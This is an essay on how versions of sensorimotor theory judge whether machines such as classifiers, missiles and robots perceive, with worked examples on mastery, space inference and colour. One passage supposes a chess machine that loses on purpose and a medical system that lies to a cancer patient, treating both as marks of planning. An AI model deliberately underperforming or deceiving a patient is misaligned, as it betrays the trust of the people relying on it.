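# How three versions of sensorimotor theory judge machine perception

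## What sensorimotor theory says and what is asked of it about machines

Sensorimotor theory is an account of perception that psychologists and philosophers have developed since the 1990s. Its central claim is that perceiving means skilfully exploring the world, with a practical grasp of how sensation changes as one moves. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë set it out together in 2001 and later took it in different directions. The philosopher Susan Hurley had independently reached a related view. All three reject the idea that perceivers take in information passively. They disagree about what else a perceiver needs, which matters when judging whether a machine perceives.

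An image classifier is a neural network that assigns labels to photographs. Given a picture of a dog on a beach, it correctly returns "dog". Has it seen a dog, or anything?

The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that record colour and brightness at each point. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to stored values, called weights, and passes the results on, until the last layer gives a score for every label. In training, engineers run the network on many photographs that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. After training, the weights stay fixed while the network is in use.

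People gathered and labelled all of that material. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, criticize this kind of training because the learner never collects data through its own interaction with the world. When the trained network is in use, its answer "dog" also has no effect on which photograph comes next. A *passive network* is one that engineers train on recorded data and run on inputs that its own outputs do not change. In a *closed loop*, a system's outputs change its next inputs through the world or a simulated world. Pak (2025), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, mentions a neural network that drives a car with an onboard camera, where each turn of the wheel changes what the camera picks up. The distinction does not depend on whether a network's weights are fixed. A network with fixed weights can steer a car, and one that keeps learning from a stream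 of recordings is still passive.

Replacing photographs with video does not help either. Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example from Goddu and colleagues, in which a system has learned from observation that traffic lights turn from green to yellow and from yellow to red. It predicts the next light well, but it has no basis for working out how to stop the traffic when the light breaks down. The example is a described case, not a test of any video model, and it bears more directly on understanding than on sight. It does show the difference between tracking a regularity and knowing what one's own intervention would do.

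### Seeing as a way of acting

One familiar view of vision implies that the classifier already does much of what matters. On this view, the eye supplies a poor, distorted image, the brain turns it into a detailed inner model of the scene, and seeing consists in having that model. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, compares this to photography. Carrying a camera to a good spot is not part of the picture, and this view likewise treats a perceiver's movement as separate from seeing.

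In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) write that "Seeing is a way of acting," a particular way of exploring the environment, rather than having an inner picture. Their main objection to the inner picture is that it does not explain seeing. They imagine anatomists finding a tiny projection room in a monkey's pineal gland, with a screen that shows exactly what the monkey is seeing. The discovery would not help explain how monkeys see, because the link between the image on the screen and the seeing would be as obscure as before. The retina already carries an excellent image of the scene, and that image is not enough to produce seeing.

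Sensorimotor theory replaces the inner picture with access to the world. The world stays where it is, and a perceiver can consult it at any moment by moving the eyes, so the brain need not hold a full copy. Part of the evidence comes from *change blindness*, the failure to notice large changes in a scene. *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (Noë, Pessoa and Thompson, 2000) describes an experiment in which Rensink and colleagues alternated a photograph with an altered version, showing a blank screen between the two. Viewers had great trouble finding changes that would otherwise have been obvious, as one would expect if the brain keeps no detailed model to compare against. But as Noë and colleagues acknowledge, the visual system might build such a model and fail to make it available to memory or speech, so the experiments weaken the case for a detailed inner picture without disproving it.

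O'Regan and Noë do not deny that brains store information, either, but they claim that representations of the environment are neither sufficient nor necessary for seeing. They did not apply this claim to image classifiers, but it can easily be extended to them. Researchers could not establish whether a trained network sees just by finding out whether it contains such representations, however rich.

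### Two classes of sensorimotor contingency

If seeing is a way of exploring, something must distinguish it from exploring by ear or by hand. O'Regan and Noë find the difference in *sensorimotor contingencies*, the lawful relations between a perceiver's movements and the resulting changes in its sensory input. They compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has scrambled the control cable, so that the levers and dials no longer match their old functions. By pressing buttons and watching how the panel changes, the engineers can still work out which lever turns the vessel and which light belongs to which sensor. The brain similarly starts with nerve signals that carry no mark of being visual or auditory.

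One class of sensorimotor contingency depends on the sense organ. When the eyes rotate, the image on the retina shifts and distorts; when the body moves forward, the image expands; when the eyelids close, it goes blank. Blinks and eye movements don't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at each ear, and moving towards the source makes the sound louder while barely changing its pitch. O'Regan and Noë hold that these different laws make seeing and hearing different senses, and that no special quality of the optic or auditory nerve is needed.

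The other class is due to objects and their properties. A round coin projects an ellipse when someone tilts it. Walking round a jug brings its handle into view and hides it again. Touch can also perceive these shapes, but a hand can enclose an object from several sides at once and does not feel it from a distance.

Both classes show up when someone looks at a straight line. When the gaze is on the line's midpoint, the line's image falls along a great arc of the eyeball. If the gaze moves up, the image falls on a different arc, which would look curved on a flattened retina. That distortion is due to the eye. If the gaze instead travels along the line, the image stays on the same receptors (O'Regan and Noë assume an infinitely long line for simplicity). This sameness is due to the line, and it holds whatever code the nerves use. Let *L* be the set of receptors that the line stimulates, *M*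 the eye movement and *c* the code that turns stimulation into nerve signals. If *M* runs along the line, then *M*(*L*) = *L*, and so *c*(*M*(*L*)) = *c*(*L*) for any *c*. Even if someone scrambled the optic nerve at random, a perceiver could still discover by moving the eye that the line is straight.

Pak gives a more general form. In the simplest, linear version of the theory, a list of numbers *s* represents the current sensory state and each action has a matrix *A*, so that the next state is *As*. Pak acknowledges that real senses are not linear and that the scheme assumes only the agent's own action changes the input. Even so, the scheme shows what a passive network lacks. Its training set may contain a million straight lines at every angle, and even sequences in which the viewpoint moves, but none of the changes were produced by the network's own actions. By the definition above, the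 regularities in its data are therefore not sensorimotor contingencies of the network.

Adding a motor would supply the contingencies, but not much more. Following Buhrmann and colleagues, Pak distinguishes relations fixed by physics, such as how the image shifts when a head turns, from patterns an agent produces over time by using those relations, such as keeping a ball centred in view to catch it. The physical relations hold for a camera on a swivel whether or not the machine uses them, so the 2001 theory also requires *mastery*, a practical and usually unstated knowledge of the contingencies that shows in how a system uses them.

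### Perceiving without moving

An obvious objection to sensorimotor theory is that people see well while keeping still. Viewers can tell whether a picture contains an animal even when it is flashed for less time than an eye movement takes to begin, about 150 milliseconds. This is close to what a classifier does, which is awkward for the theory.

O'Regan and Noë explain seeing without movement in two slightly different ways. In their paper, they call it an exception and suggest that viewers of flashed pictures rely on a few distinctive features of familiar things. When Nazir and O'Regan made unfamiliar symbols vanish as soon as the eyes moved, people needed hundreds of trials to tell three of them apart, and often failed again when a symbol appeared half a degree from where they had learned it. In their reply to critics, O'Regan and Noë say that experience requires knowledge of how movement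 would change the input, but not movement itself. On this view, a paralysed person can see, provided that she once had some control over her visual input.

The second answer seems stronger, and it implies that the objection to a passive network must be that the network never had a period of control from which to learn what moving does. Staying still while it processes a photograph does not disqualify the network.

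Two experiments suggest that such a period matters, at least for animals and people. In the work of Held and Hein, which Pak summarises, one kitten's visual input depended on its own movements while another's did not, and only the first learned to recognise the edge of a drop. O'Regan and Noë cite early trials of a device that turned a television camera's image into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. Users mostly failed to identify objects when the camera was fixed, but succeeded once they could move it, and they came to perceive the objects as out in the world. O'Regan and Noë treat this as direct support for their theory. It is weaker evidence about machines, because classifiers routinely identify objects from fixed cameras and so evidently don't need the movement that people needed. It remains an open question whether classifiers also have anything like the users' sense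 of objects out in the world.

### Three questions about one machine

Someone who says that a network "sees" tumours may mean only that its labels agree with a radiologist's. They could also mean that the system perceives, that it is aware of what it perceives, or that perceiving feels like something to it. These three claims are stronger, and people often conflate them.

O'Regan and Noë use the example of a distracted driver to show that someone can exercise mastery of visual laws without being aware of what she sees. The driver steers and brakes correctly while absorbed in conversation, and her brain is attuned to the visual laws that govern the road, but she is like an automatic pilot with respect to the red of the car ahead. She becomes aware of the colour when she thinks about it, mentions it or lets it affect a decision. In the 2001 sense, *perceptual awareness* means using the exercise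 of mastery in thought, planning or speech.

O'Regan and Noë reject the idea that the driver perceived the colour all along and only lacked awareness of it. They allow that awareness comes in degrees, but insist that "in the complete absence of current access, there is no perception". They therefore give the first two questions the same answer, and a reader who separates them departs from the 2001 theory. The separation is still useful for machines, since a system might use visual laws to control its movements well without having anything resembling thought or planning.

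The question about feeling caused the most trouble. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes awareness, in which information is available to control behaviour and speech, from conscious experience, whose links to behaviour he regards as inessential. He therefore thinks that answering the question about awareness leaves the question about feeling open. O'Regan and Noë are sceptical of this notion of consciousness. They accept that experience has a qualitative character, but they locate that character in what the perceiver does, and claim that explaining what the perceiver does leaves nothing about experience unexplained. The journal's editor objected that "what is seen is felt, not merely registered, processed, and acted upon". Anyone who shares his worry can accept that a robot meets every condition in the 2001 theory and still doubt that it feels anything.

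### Body, life and design

O'Regan and Noë's reply to critics also addresses whether a machine could have experiences under the 2001 theory. The philosopher Ned Block had argued that the sensorimotor contingencies of a paralysed and almost blind person would be simple enough to program into a laptop. The theory would then imply, absurdly in his view, that the laptop had that person's visual experience. O'Regan and Noë answered that programming the contingencies into a laptop would not give it practical familiarity with them, and that it is hard to see how a machine without a body could acquire that familiarity. They added that the laptop has no capacity for thought or attention. But they were willing to say that a suitably embodied robot would have experiences if it had mastered the contingencies and could use that mastery in planning and acting.

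What they asked of the robot was a body. They did not ask that it be alive. These are separate demands, though people who say that computers are "disembodied" often seem to have both in mind. A robot vacuum cleaner has wheels, sensors and a shape that limits where it can go, but it does not grow, feed or keep itself in existence. Rafiee and Sutton likewise treat embodiment and autonomy as distinct ideas. In the tradition they draw on, autonomy often rests on an organism's continual production and maintenance of itself, which gives it a stake in how things go. The *life requirement* is the claim that only a living being can have a mind or perceive, and Noë came to hold it later. (Whether a simulated body can do the work of a physical one is another matter again; Pak's definitions cover both.)

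The two demands exclude machines in different ways. A passive network fails because of how people built and used it. Engineers could remove that obstacle, though perhaps not others, by installing the same weights in a robot whose outputs turn its camera. Block's laptop is in a similar position, since someone could give it a body. Both are *excluded by design*. But if the life requirement is correct, no rearrangement of cameras, motors and training will turn a non-living machine into a perceiver, and such machines are *excluded in principle*. Two people can therefore agree that today's image classifiers see nothing and still disagree entirely about what engineers might build. Rafiee and Sutton want researchers to bring more action and interaction into AI. They don't claim that this would lead to machine perception, and it could do so only if the exclusion is by design.

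### The three authors

O'Regan studied theoretical physics in England before moving to Paris in 1975 to work in experimental psychology. He studied eye movements in reading, helped discover change blindness, and came to doubt the standard account of why the world looks stable when the eyes keep moving. His later work focuses on why sensations have the quality they do and what it takes to be conscious of that quality.

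Noë trained in philosophy at Oxford and Harvard. In his book *Action in Perception*, he models perception on a blind person tapping around a cluttered room, getting to know the space bit by bit through skilled movement. He calls his position the enactive approach, in which bodily skill is part of perception itself. O'Regan is more interested in the quality of sensation.

Hurley (1954–2007) was a philosopher at the University of Bristol. She published *Consciousness in Action* in 1998, three years before O'Regan and Noë's paper, so her view cannot be an offshoot of theirs. Noë credits her with naming the "input-output picture" that he attacks, in which perception is input from world to mind, action is output from mind to world, and thought comes in between. Times Higher Education's *Self emerges from the myths* illustrates this picture with a man who ducks a ball amid the sound of glass and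 then boxes the ears of a boy holding a cricket bat. The sights and sounds are the input, and the ducking and the blow are the output. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Perception, Action, and Consciousness* places Hurley in the same broad family as O'Regan and Noë, but lists her account separately from the enactive or sensorimotor ones.

One of Hurley's objections to the picture applies especially to neural networks, which are ordinarily described in terms of "input" and "output". A whole person or animal perceives and acts, whereas input and output are causal events in the mechanisms inside, at what philosophers call the *subpersonal* level. Hurley argued that the distinction between perception and action does not map onto the distinction between input and output. If she is right, showing that a network takes in pixels does not show that it perceives. In the introduction to her book, she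 also complained that theorists study the route from input to output but neglect the route back, from output through the environment to new input, although it is just as complex and causally continuous with the first. A passive network has no route back, because its output, such as the word "dog", goes to a screen or a file and does not affect which photograph it receives next.

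## Mastery of sensorimotor laws, tested on a guided missile

O'Regan and Noë explain mastery with the example of a missile that uses a camera to home in on an enemy aeroplane, zigzagging to avoid fire. When the missile turns left, the aeroplane's image shifts to the right. When it slows down, the image shrinks because the aeroplane is drawing away. The guidance system has to allow for such changes to stay on target, and O'Regan and Noë describe a system that does so as "tuned to" the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking aeroplanes. They first put quotation marks around the claim that it has mastery of these contingencies, but drop the marks a few lines later.

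The example introduces their conditions for vision. Both kinds of contingency, those due to the sense organ and those due to objects, must govern how a perceiver explores its surroundings. The perceiver must have mastered these contingencies and be currently exercising that mastery. To be aware of what it sees, it must also use this exercise of mastery in thought and planning.

### The missile's laws in numbers

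O'Regan and Noë give no figures, but they can be calculated from a simple camera model. If *f* is the focal length in pixels and *θ* is the angle between the camera's axis and the target, the target's image lies *x* = *f* tan *θ* pixels from the centre of the picture. With a focal length of 800 pixels and a target 5 degrees to the right, *x* is about 70. If the missile turns 3 degrees to the left, the target is 8 degrees off the axis and its image moves out to about 112 pixels. If the missile turns 3 degrees to the right instead, the image moves in to about 28 pixels.

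This law is due to the camera, so a cloud in the same direction would shift just as far as an aeroplane. The same 3-degree turn moves an image by 42 pixels if it starts at the centre of the picture, but by 58 pixels if it starts 30 degrees out, because a flat sensor stretches the scene towards its edges. The missile's laws therefore differ in detail from those of a round eye.

Under another law, an object of width *W* at range *R* has an image *w* = *fW*/*R* pixels wide. An aeroplane with a 10-metre wingspan therefore covers 8 pixels at 1,000 metres and 10 pixels at 800 metres. O'Regan and Noë count the relation between distance and image size among the laws of the apparatus, since it holds for every object. But how fast an image grows depends on the object. A drone with a 5-metre wingspan, 500 metres away, also covers 8 pixels, but it covers about 13 after the missile has come 200 metres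 closer. The missile can therefore use movement to distinguish the drone from the aeroplane when their widths in a single frame are the same. If the target stays still and the missile advances by a known distance *a*, the target's original range is *aw*₂/(*w*₂ − *w*₁), where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the image widths before and after. For the aeroplane this gives 200 × 10/2, or 1,000 metres.

Changes in an outline are more clearly due to the object. As the missile swings round from behind the aeroplane to its side, the wings appear shorter and the fuselage longer. A balloon's outline would not change in this way. O'Regan and Noë call the division into two classes "somewhat artificial", because many laws depend on both the sensor and the thing it samples.

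### The broken missile

Suppose the guidance system breaks down. The camera still works and its signals still enter the system, but the system no longer uses them properly. O'Regan and Noë conclude that it has lost its mastery of tracking.

Suppose a fault reverses the steering. The target appears 70 pixels to the right, so the missile turns 3 degrees left, the image moves out to 112 pixels, and the missile turns left again. Every law of the camera still holds, and each frame is as sharp as before. The only fault is in how the system uses the frames, so mastery cannot consist in having good images or in being subject to the right laws.

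A passive network fails at an earlier point than the broken missile because it has no sensorimotor contingencies to master. The missile does have them, since its movements change its input, but it gets them wrong.

The requirement that mastery be exercised *now* excludes knowledge that a system has but isn't using. A missile may store programs for following several kinds of aeroplane, which differ in speed and in how they turn. O'Regan and Noë allow that it has mastery of all of them, but only the program it is currently following corresponds to what a perceiver currently sees. A missile in a hangar may have all these programs without exercising any of them.

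O'Regan and Noë hold that experience does not require movement, and they illustrate this with an example from Donald MacKay. A blind person holds a bottle without moving her hand. Her skin soon signals very little, yet she still feels a bottle, because her brain is ready for what would happen if her hand slid up to the narrow neck or down to the paper label. Being ready for the results of a movement can therefore count as exercising mastery, even if she never makes the movement.

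Readiness is harder to check in a machine than steering. Engineers can find out which program is guiding a missile, but it is less obvious how they could tell whether a motionless robot is ready for the effects of moving or merely stores data about them. O'Regan and Noë say that people with new glasses see distortions for a while when they move their heads, because the old laws no longer hold. Engineers could try a similar test on a robot by changing its lens while it stands still and checking whether its first movement produces an error signal or a correction. That would be some evidence of readiness, though a simple predictor might also pass.

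### Whose purpose?

O'Regan and Noë add that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's behaviour and purpose in its usual setting. If a fairground used the same guidance system as an attraction, the system might need to make frightening lunges that a real missile would avoid. A turn that throws the target from 70 pixels out to 112 is a mistake for the missile but may be what the ride's owner wants. The optics are the same in both cases, so knowing every law that relates the machine's movements to its input is not enough to tell whether the machine has mastered those laws.

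They then remark that even the broken missile has "a kind of ineffectual mastery", which is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that it has none. In *Knowing what?*, the philosopher Hutto (2005) asks why we shouldn't say instead that it has a perfectly sound mastery of different contingencies, the ones that describe what it now does. Comparing the two missiles' behaviour shows only that they differ, so calling one of them broken requires an independent standard. Hutto thinks this standard is easy to find for artefacts, since people know in advance what they built them to do. For eyes and lungs, he appeals to biological function, meaning roughly the beneficial results that organs of that type produced in the past.

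The 2001 theory seems to accept a designer's purpose as enough for mastery. O'Regan and Noë do not ask where a system's purpose comes from, and in their main example it plainly comes from the people who built the missile. But suppose the army sells a working missile to the fairground without altering it. The missile had mastery of its task as a weapon, but it performs badly as a ride. If mastery is part of perceiving, then whether the machine perceives could depend on whether it has been sold, although perceiving is supposed to be something the machine itself does.

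If we instead inferred the machine's purpose from its own corrections, we could not call a missile with reversed steering broken. A homing missile reduces the target's offset whenever it grows, whoever owns the missile. A missile with reversed steering increases the offset just as reliably, so by this standard its purpose would be to avoid aeroplanes, and it would be working correctly.

A trained network perhaps has a stronger claim to mastery than the missile that changes hands. Engineers choose a score as the standard of success, and training adjusts the network's weights to meet it, so their purpose has at least affected how the network works. The purpose is still the engineers', so it would not be enough on Noë's later view, which requires a mind to have purposes of its own. But the 2001 conditions do not require that success or failure matter to the system, so under them a designer's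 purpose seems to be sufficient for mastery, even if the consequences are odd.

### Finding space in unlabelled signals

The missile's designers presumably gave it both its laws and its purpose, since an engineer can write the formula for *x* into the software. O'Regan and Noë imagine a machine that discovers such laws for itself, a neural network connected to an eye-like sensor and a muscle-like device that moves the sensor. They expect the network to learn the laws of its own apparatus first, because these hold whatever is in view. It would also learn to separate what it can systematically control from what it can't, which they describe as a notion of "self". It would form a notion of "object" from things that can leave the scene and return to it.

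In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) turned part of this prediction into a working procedure. They simulated an organism with arbitrary connections to its sensors and muscles, and showed how its brain could work out a basic fact about the space around it from the signals alone.

The procedure relies on the fact that a perceiver can cancel some changes in the world by moving. If an object moves a metre away, walking a metre forward restores the old view. If the object changes from green to red, no walking will undo the change. The changes that movement can cancel reveal the space that the perceiver and the object share. The documentation of a later reimplementation, Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, sets out the steps:

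1. Hold the motor commands fixed while the surroundings change, and discard any signal that stays constant. Such signals carry information only about the body, such as the position of a limb.
2. Keep the surroundings fixed, vary the motor commands, and count the independent ways in which the remaining signals change. Call this number *p*.
3. Hold the commands fixed, vary the surroundings, and count again. Call this number *e*.
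4. Vary both together and count once more. Call this number *b*.

The number of independent changes that movement can cancel is then *d* = *p* + *e* − *b*, the ordinary rule for the overlap of two spaces. If the body and the surroundings produced different sensory changes, with none in common, *b* would equal *p* + *e*. A change that both can produce counts once in *p* and once in *e* but only once in *b*, so subtracting *b* leaves the number of shared changes.

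Suppose an eye slides along a rail and can close by degrees. It faces a lamp that slides along a parallel rail and can change colour. The eye alone can vary its input in two ways, through its position and its lid, so *p* = 2. The lamp alone can also vary the input in two ways, through its position and colour, so *e* = 2. When both vary, the input depends on the distance along the rail between eye and lamp, the lid and the colour. So *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, which is correct for a world with a single line to move along.

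In a follow-up, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated rat's head. It had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. A random mixture turned these 90 signals into 300 inputs, and another turned 300 motor outputs into the 16 settings that controlled the head and eyes. The algorithm had no information about which inputs came from an eye or a whisker, or what any output moved. The surroundings consisted of nine lights.

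With the lights fixed, the algorithm found 14 independent kinds of sensory change. There were 16 settings, but each eye's lid and pupil both alter only how much light enters, so those two settings count as one for each eye. With the motor outputs fixed, it found 27 kinds of change, three directions of movement for each of the nine lights. Combined, the two sets spanned only 35 dimensions, so they shared 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 dimensions.

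Six is the right answer for a three-dimensional world because a rigid body can move in six ways there, three by translation and three by rotation. In a space of *n* dimensions, the number is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives one for a line, three for a plane and six for ordinary space. The algorithm also found motor commands that moved the rat's whole head rigidly, whereas random commands had moved the head and eyes without coordination. It could not yet distinguish translation from rotation.

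The experiment's design helped considerably. The researchers arranged periods in which only the head or only the lights changed, which an animal can't count on. The formula also detects every change that the body can cancel, including changes that aren't spatial. For example, half-closing an eye can compensate for a brighter lamp, according to the Neurorobotics Project's documentation. This complication did not arise in the experiment because the lights around the rat only moved.

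Later simulations relaxed some of the limits. *Perception of the structure of the physical world* had already replaced an earlier estimation method that needed unrealistic accuracy. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) reports a technique that, unlike earlier linear methods, can handle movements of realistic size. But it too used a simple simulated agent and left trials on real robots for later. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), a neural network captured regularities due to space while learning to predict its sensory input. The result was much the same whether the network's internal representation had 3 dimensions or 25, and it held for a more complicated simulated arm.

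These results show that a machine can extract a law of the relevant kind without labels, at least in simple simulated worlds. It is doubtful that this gives the machine mastery of the law. The virtual rat has no use for its discovery, since it has no target to follow and no standard by which its movements succeed or fail, and Philipona and colleagues end by asking what can be done with their first results. The missile, by contrast, can use laws that it never had to find.

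### From steering to awareness

A working missile in flight arguably exercises mastery of the laws of tracking, if its designer's purpose is enough for that. O'Regan and Noë do not conclude that the missile is aware of the aeroplane. On their account, it is in the same position as the distracted driver, whom they compare to an autopilot.

They say thought and planning are missing, and they require both of "a creature (or a machine for that matter)". In an endnote, they add that awareness comes in degrees and that they are willing to call machines aware to exactly the extent that machines can plan and behave rationally. In 2001, they judged that extent to be small. They would have thought more highly of a chess machine that lost on purpose to avoid upsetting a child, or a medical system that lied to a cancer patient about his condition.

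Neither example involves sight. A text-only chatbot could soften a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings, but it would have no visual skill for its planning to draw on. The theory requires planning and visual skill to be connected, so adding a planner to a missile would not satisfy it if the planner never used the missile's tracking ability.

It is less clear how little is enough for awareness. O'Regan and Noë describe a driver who does not notice that a traffic light is red, but realizes because of it that he will be late. They count this as some degree of awareness. They also discuss DF, a patient with brain damage who cannot describe what she sees but can use it to guide her actions. The neuroscientists Milner and Goodale concluded that she lacks visual awareness of it, but O'Regan and Noë call her partially aware.

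If DF counts as having some awareness because she can guide her actions, it is not obvious why an autopilot, which also guides action, should count as having none. Perhaps the difference is that DF reaches for things because she wants them, so her visual skill serves her own plans, whereas the autopilot has no plans. O'Regan and Noë do not say this explicitly. O'Regan later added the requirement that a system be able to turn to other facts about itself and its situation while using a quality, which would exclude the autopilot more clearly.

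### The ping-pong robot

In a commentary printed with the 2001 paper, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that existing machines satisfied the theory. They described a robot that plays ping-pong using visual input, learns its own sensorimotor contingencies and applies them to simple goals, such as winning by not too many points. Robots of this general kind existed, and they cited one from 1988. They found it implausible that such a robot had even modest visual experience. They suggested that the theory might explain how experiences get their particular content but leave open why there is any experience at all.

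O'Regan and Noë agreed that the robot, as described, was probably not perceptually conscious, and claimed that their theory predicted this because the robot was too simple. It lacked the background of intentions, thoughts, concepts and language that makes talk of experience appropriate, and its mastery was crude compared with the enormously complicated ways movement affects an animal's senses. But they thought that if a robot used its mastery to engage with the world "in a thoughtful and adaptable way", we would have to grant it at least primitive visual experience.

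This reply is only partly convincing. A robot that holds back to avoid winning by too much is doing a little planning, so by the endnote's standard it should have a little awareness. O'Regan and Noë could accept that, since they deny only that the robot has consciousness of the kind people usually attribute to animals or humans. Language, which they also mention, is harder to accept as a requirement because it would exclude animals too. It makes more sense as one of several things that together make a richer mind.

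The reply also does not fully meet Clark and Toribio's doubt. If fast, accurate use of contingencies leaves open whether a system feels anything, it is unclear why more of the same, with more planning, would settle the question. O'Regan and Noë rely on two further features of perceptual contact: moving the body changes the input, and sudden changes in the object grab the perceiver's attention. They claim that if the robot had these features as well as mastery and planning, it would itself agree that it has experience. Readers who expect an explanation of feeling that goes beyond function will probably not be persuaded.

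Clark and Toribio also worried about what they called "sensorimotor chauvinism". If experience depends on the exact laws of eye movement, a being whose eyes jump slightly faster than human eyes should have different experiences, and they saw no reason to assume so. O'Regan and Noë replied that it depends on how finely one describes the laws. At a coarse level, blind users of the vibrating device share enough of the laws of vision for their perception to count as a kind of seeing, but when the laws are described finely, a different body means a different experience. This is fairly permissive towards machines, since a robot's camera would not exclude it from seeing, though it would make the robot's seeing unlike a person's.

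### Does mastery need stored rules?

Hutto objects mainly to the theory's use of the word "knowledge". He starts from Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing *how* to do something, such as tie a reef knot, and knowing *that* something is the case. Ryle argued that skill can't consist in knowing rules, because applying a rule at the right moment is itself a skill. If that skill required a further rule, there would be no end to the rules.

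O'Regan and Noë say that by mastery they mean know-how, but Hutto finds that they keep describing it as knowledge of facts. They write of the brain judging, assuming and concluding things. They explain seeing a stationary object as knowing that its image would shift one way on the retina if the eyes moved left and the other way if they moved right. Hutto tries rewriting this as know-how, but the result is implausible because hardly anyone knows how to move their eyes so as to shift an image on the retina. He thinks seeing is more like breathing than like tying shoelaces. Lungs can malfunction, but not because they lack knowledge. Laws may likewise describe a process without guiding it, just as a falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without having any mastery of it.

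He also argues that if seeing requires mastery, people whose expectations turn out wrong should stop seeing, but usually they are just surprised. If imperfect mastery only makes them see differently, mastery doesn't explain why they see at all. He therefore proposes dropping the mastery requirement. In his version, seeing is an activity of exploring the world, and its character depends on the contingencies themselves, which the perceiver need not know in any sense.

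The dispute matters for machines because computers are good at storing rules. If mastery meant storing the right rules, there would be a much stronger case that Block's laptop can see.

A case that O'Regan and Noë use against Block also suggests a good answer to Hutto. One person has just put on goggles that reverse the visual scene, and another has worn the same kind long enough to adapt. The same laws now relate their movements to their input, so Hutto's version has trouble explaining why their experiences differ. The two people differ in how they have learned to deal with those laws, and "mastery" is a reasonable name for that. Hutto might reply that the adapted person simply explores differently, but she keeps her ability while standing still, so it has to be a lasting capacity as well as a pattern of movement.

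Such a capacity need not be a stored rule. A simple circuit can make a missile turn towards the target at a rate proportional to the image's distance from the centre. Reversing one connection makes the missile steer away. Neither circuit stores or looks up a law, but only the first can guide the missile to its target. Mastery in this sense also comes in degrees, which softens Hutto's dilemma. A person can be wrong about some effects of movement and still be competent with most of them, and being surprised is different from being totally incompetent.

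O'Regan and Noë did not always defend themselves this way. When accused of behaviourism, they wrote that the brain must form categories such as red and blue from the contingencies and then manipulate concepts, as an expert system might. An expert system is a program that applies explicit rules, so the comparison is open to Hutto's complaint. A defender could accept concepts and representations in the theory's account of awareness, thought and planning, and still treat the underlying mastery as a practical capacity. In that case, finding the formula *x* = *f* tan *θ* in a missile's software would not be enough to establish mastery, and an engineer would have to check whether the missile turns the right way.

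## O'Regan: sensory quality plus cognitive access

O'Regan and Noë claimed in 2001 that there is no perception without access. In his later work, O'Regan uses sensorimotor contingencies to explain why a sensation has the quality it has, and a demanding kind of thought to explain why someone is conscious of that quality. He set out this account in his 2011 book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*, defended it in a debate with Ned Block, *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), and refined it in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* (2014).

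As a result, O'Regan now says an absent-minded driver who stops at a red light experiences the red but isn't conscious of it. He calls the experienced quality of a sensation *feel*, and he often puts his problem as a question about robots, such as what engineers would need to add before a robot could truly feel a finger touching it.

### The softness of a sponge

A sponge gives way when someone presses it. O'Regan holds that the softness the person feels is this law of their interaction with the sponge, and that the brain does not produce it. The brain does control the fingers, register the changes in touch and recognize a familiar pattern. But many mechanisms share this work, and O'Regan thinks it makes no sense to look among them for the one that generates softness.

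This would explain why people find softness hard to describe. They know that an interaction belongs to the category they call "soft", but they have no access to the details of muscle and pressure that make it so. O'Regan also thinks this account removes the old puzzle of whether a soft sponge might feel hard to someone else, since the question makes no sense if feeling softness means finding that something yields. There are many ways to press a sponge, so the law does not depend on human muscles, and a robot hand with motors could meet it too.

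Block replies that softness is too easy a case. A dictionary defines "soft" as yielding readily to touch, and people feel objects by doing something with their hands, so feeling softness involves an activity on any theory of experience. Feeling hot or feeling pain involves no such activity. O'Regan admits that colour and smell do not seem to involve action either, and he calls extending his account to all sensations a wager.

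### Colour as the hard case

When people carry red paper from sunshine into shade or tilt it towards a window, the light that reaches their eyes changes in a way that depends on the paper. O'Regan identifies the feel of red with laws that describe such changes, even though looking at red paper does not seem to require doing anything. In *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, Philipona and O'Regan (2006) tried to show that these laws explain why red, yellow, green and blue seem more basic than other colours, without any appeal to how the brain processes colour.

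The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor. Let *u* be their three responses to the light falling on a surface, and *v* their three responses to the light the surface reflects. Philipona and O'Regan represented each surface by a matrix *A*, a table of nine numbers, such that *v* = *Au*. The same matrix is a close approximation for all natural lights, so it describes how the surface changes the light in sunshine, under cloud or in shade.

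They then looked for patterns of receptor response that a surface only dims, leaving their proportions the same. These patterns are the eigenvectors of *A*, and the factors by which the surface dims them are its eigenvalues. Most surfaces have three such patterns. A neutral grey dims all three equally. A surface with factors of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.04 almost wipes out two of them, so the reflected signal varies along little more than one dimension, whatever light falls on the surface. Philipona and O'Regan call such surfaces singular. To measure how singular a surface is, they order its three factors from largest to smallest, divide each by the next, rescale the two ratios and take the larger. Before rescaling, the ratios are 16 and 1.25 for this surface and both 1 for the grey.

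For comparison, they used the World Color Survey, in which about 2,640 speakers of 110 languages chose the best example of each of their basic colour words from a chart of coloured chips. Letters on the chart mark eight levels of lightness, and numbers mark 40 hues.

| Colour | Most singular chip | Chip that speakers chose most often | Speakers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | G2 | G1 | 668 |
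| Yellow | C9 | C9 | 752 |
| Green | F16 | F17 | 351 |
| Blue | H31 | F29 | 253 |

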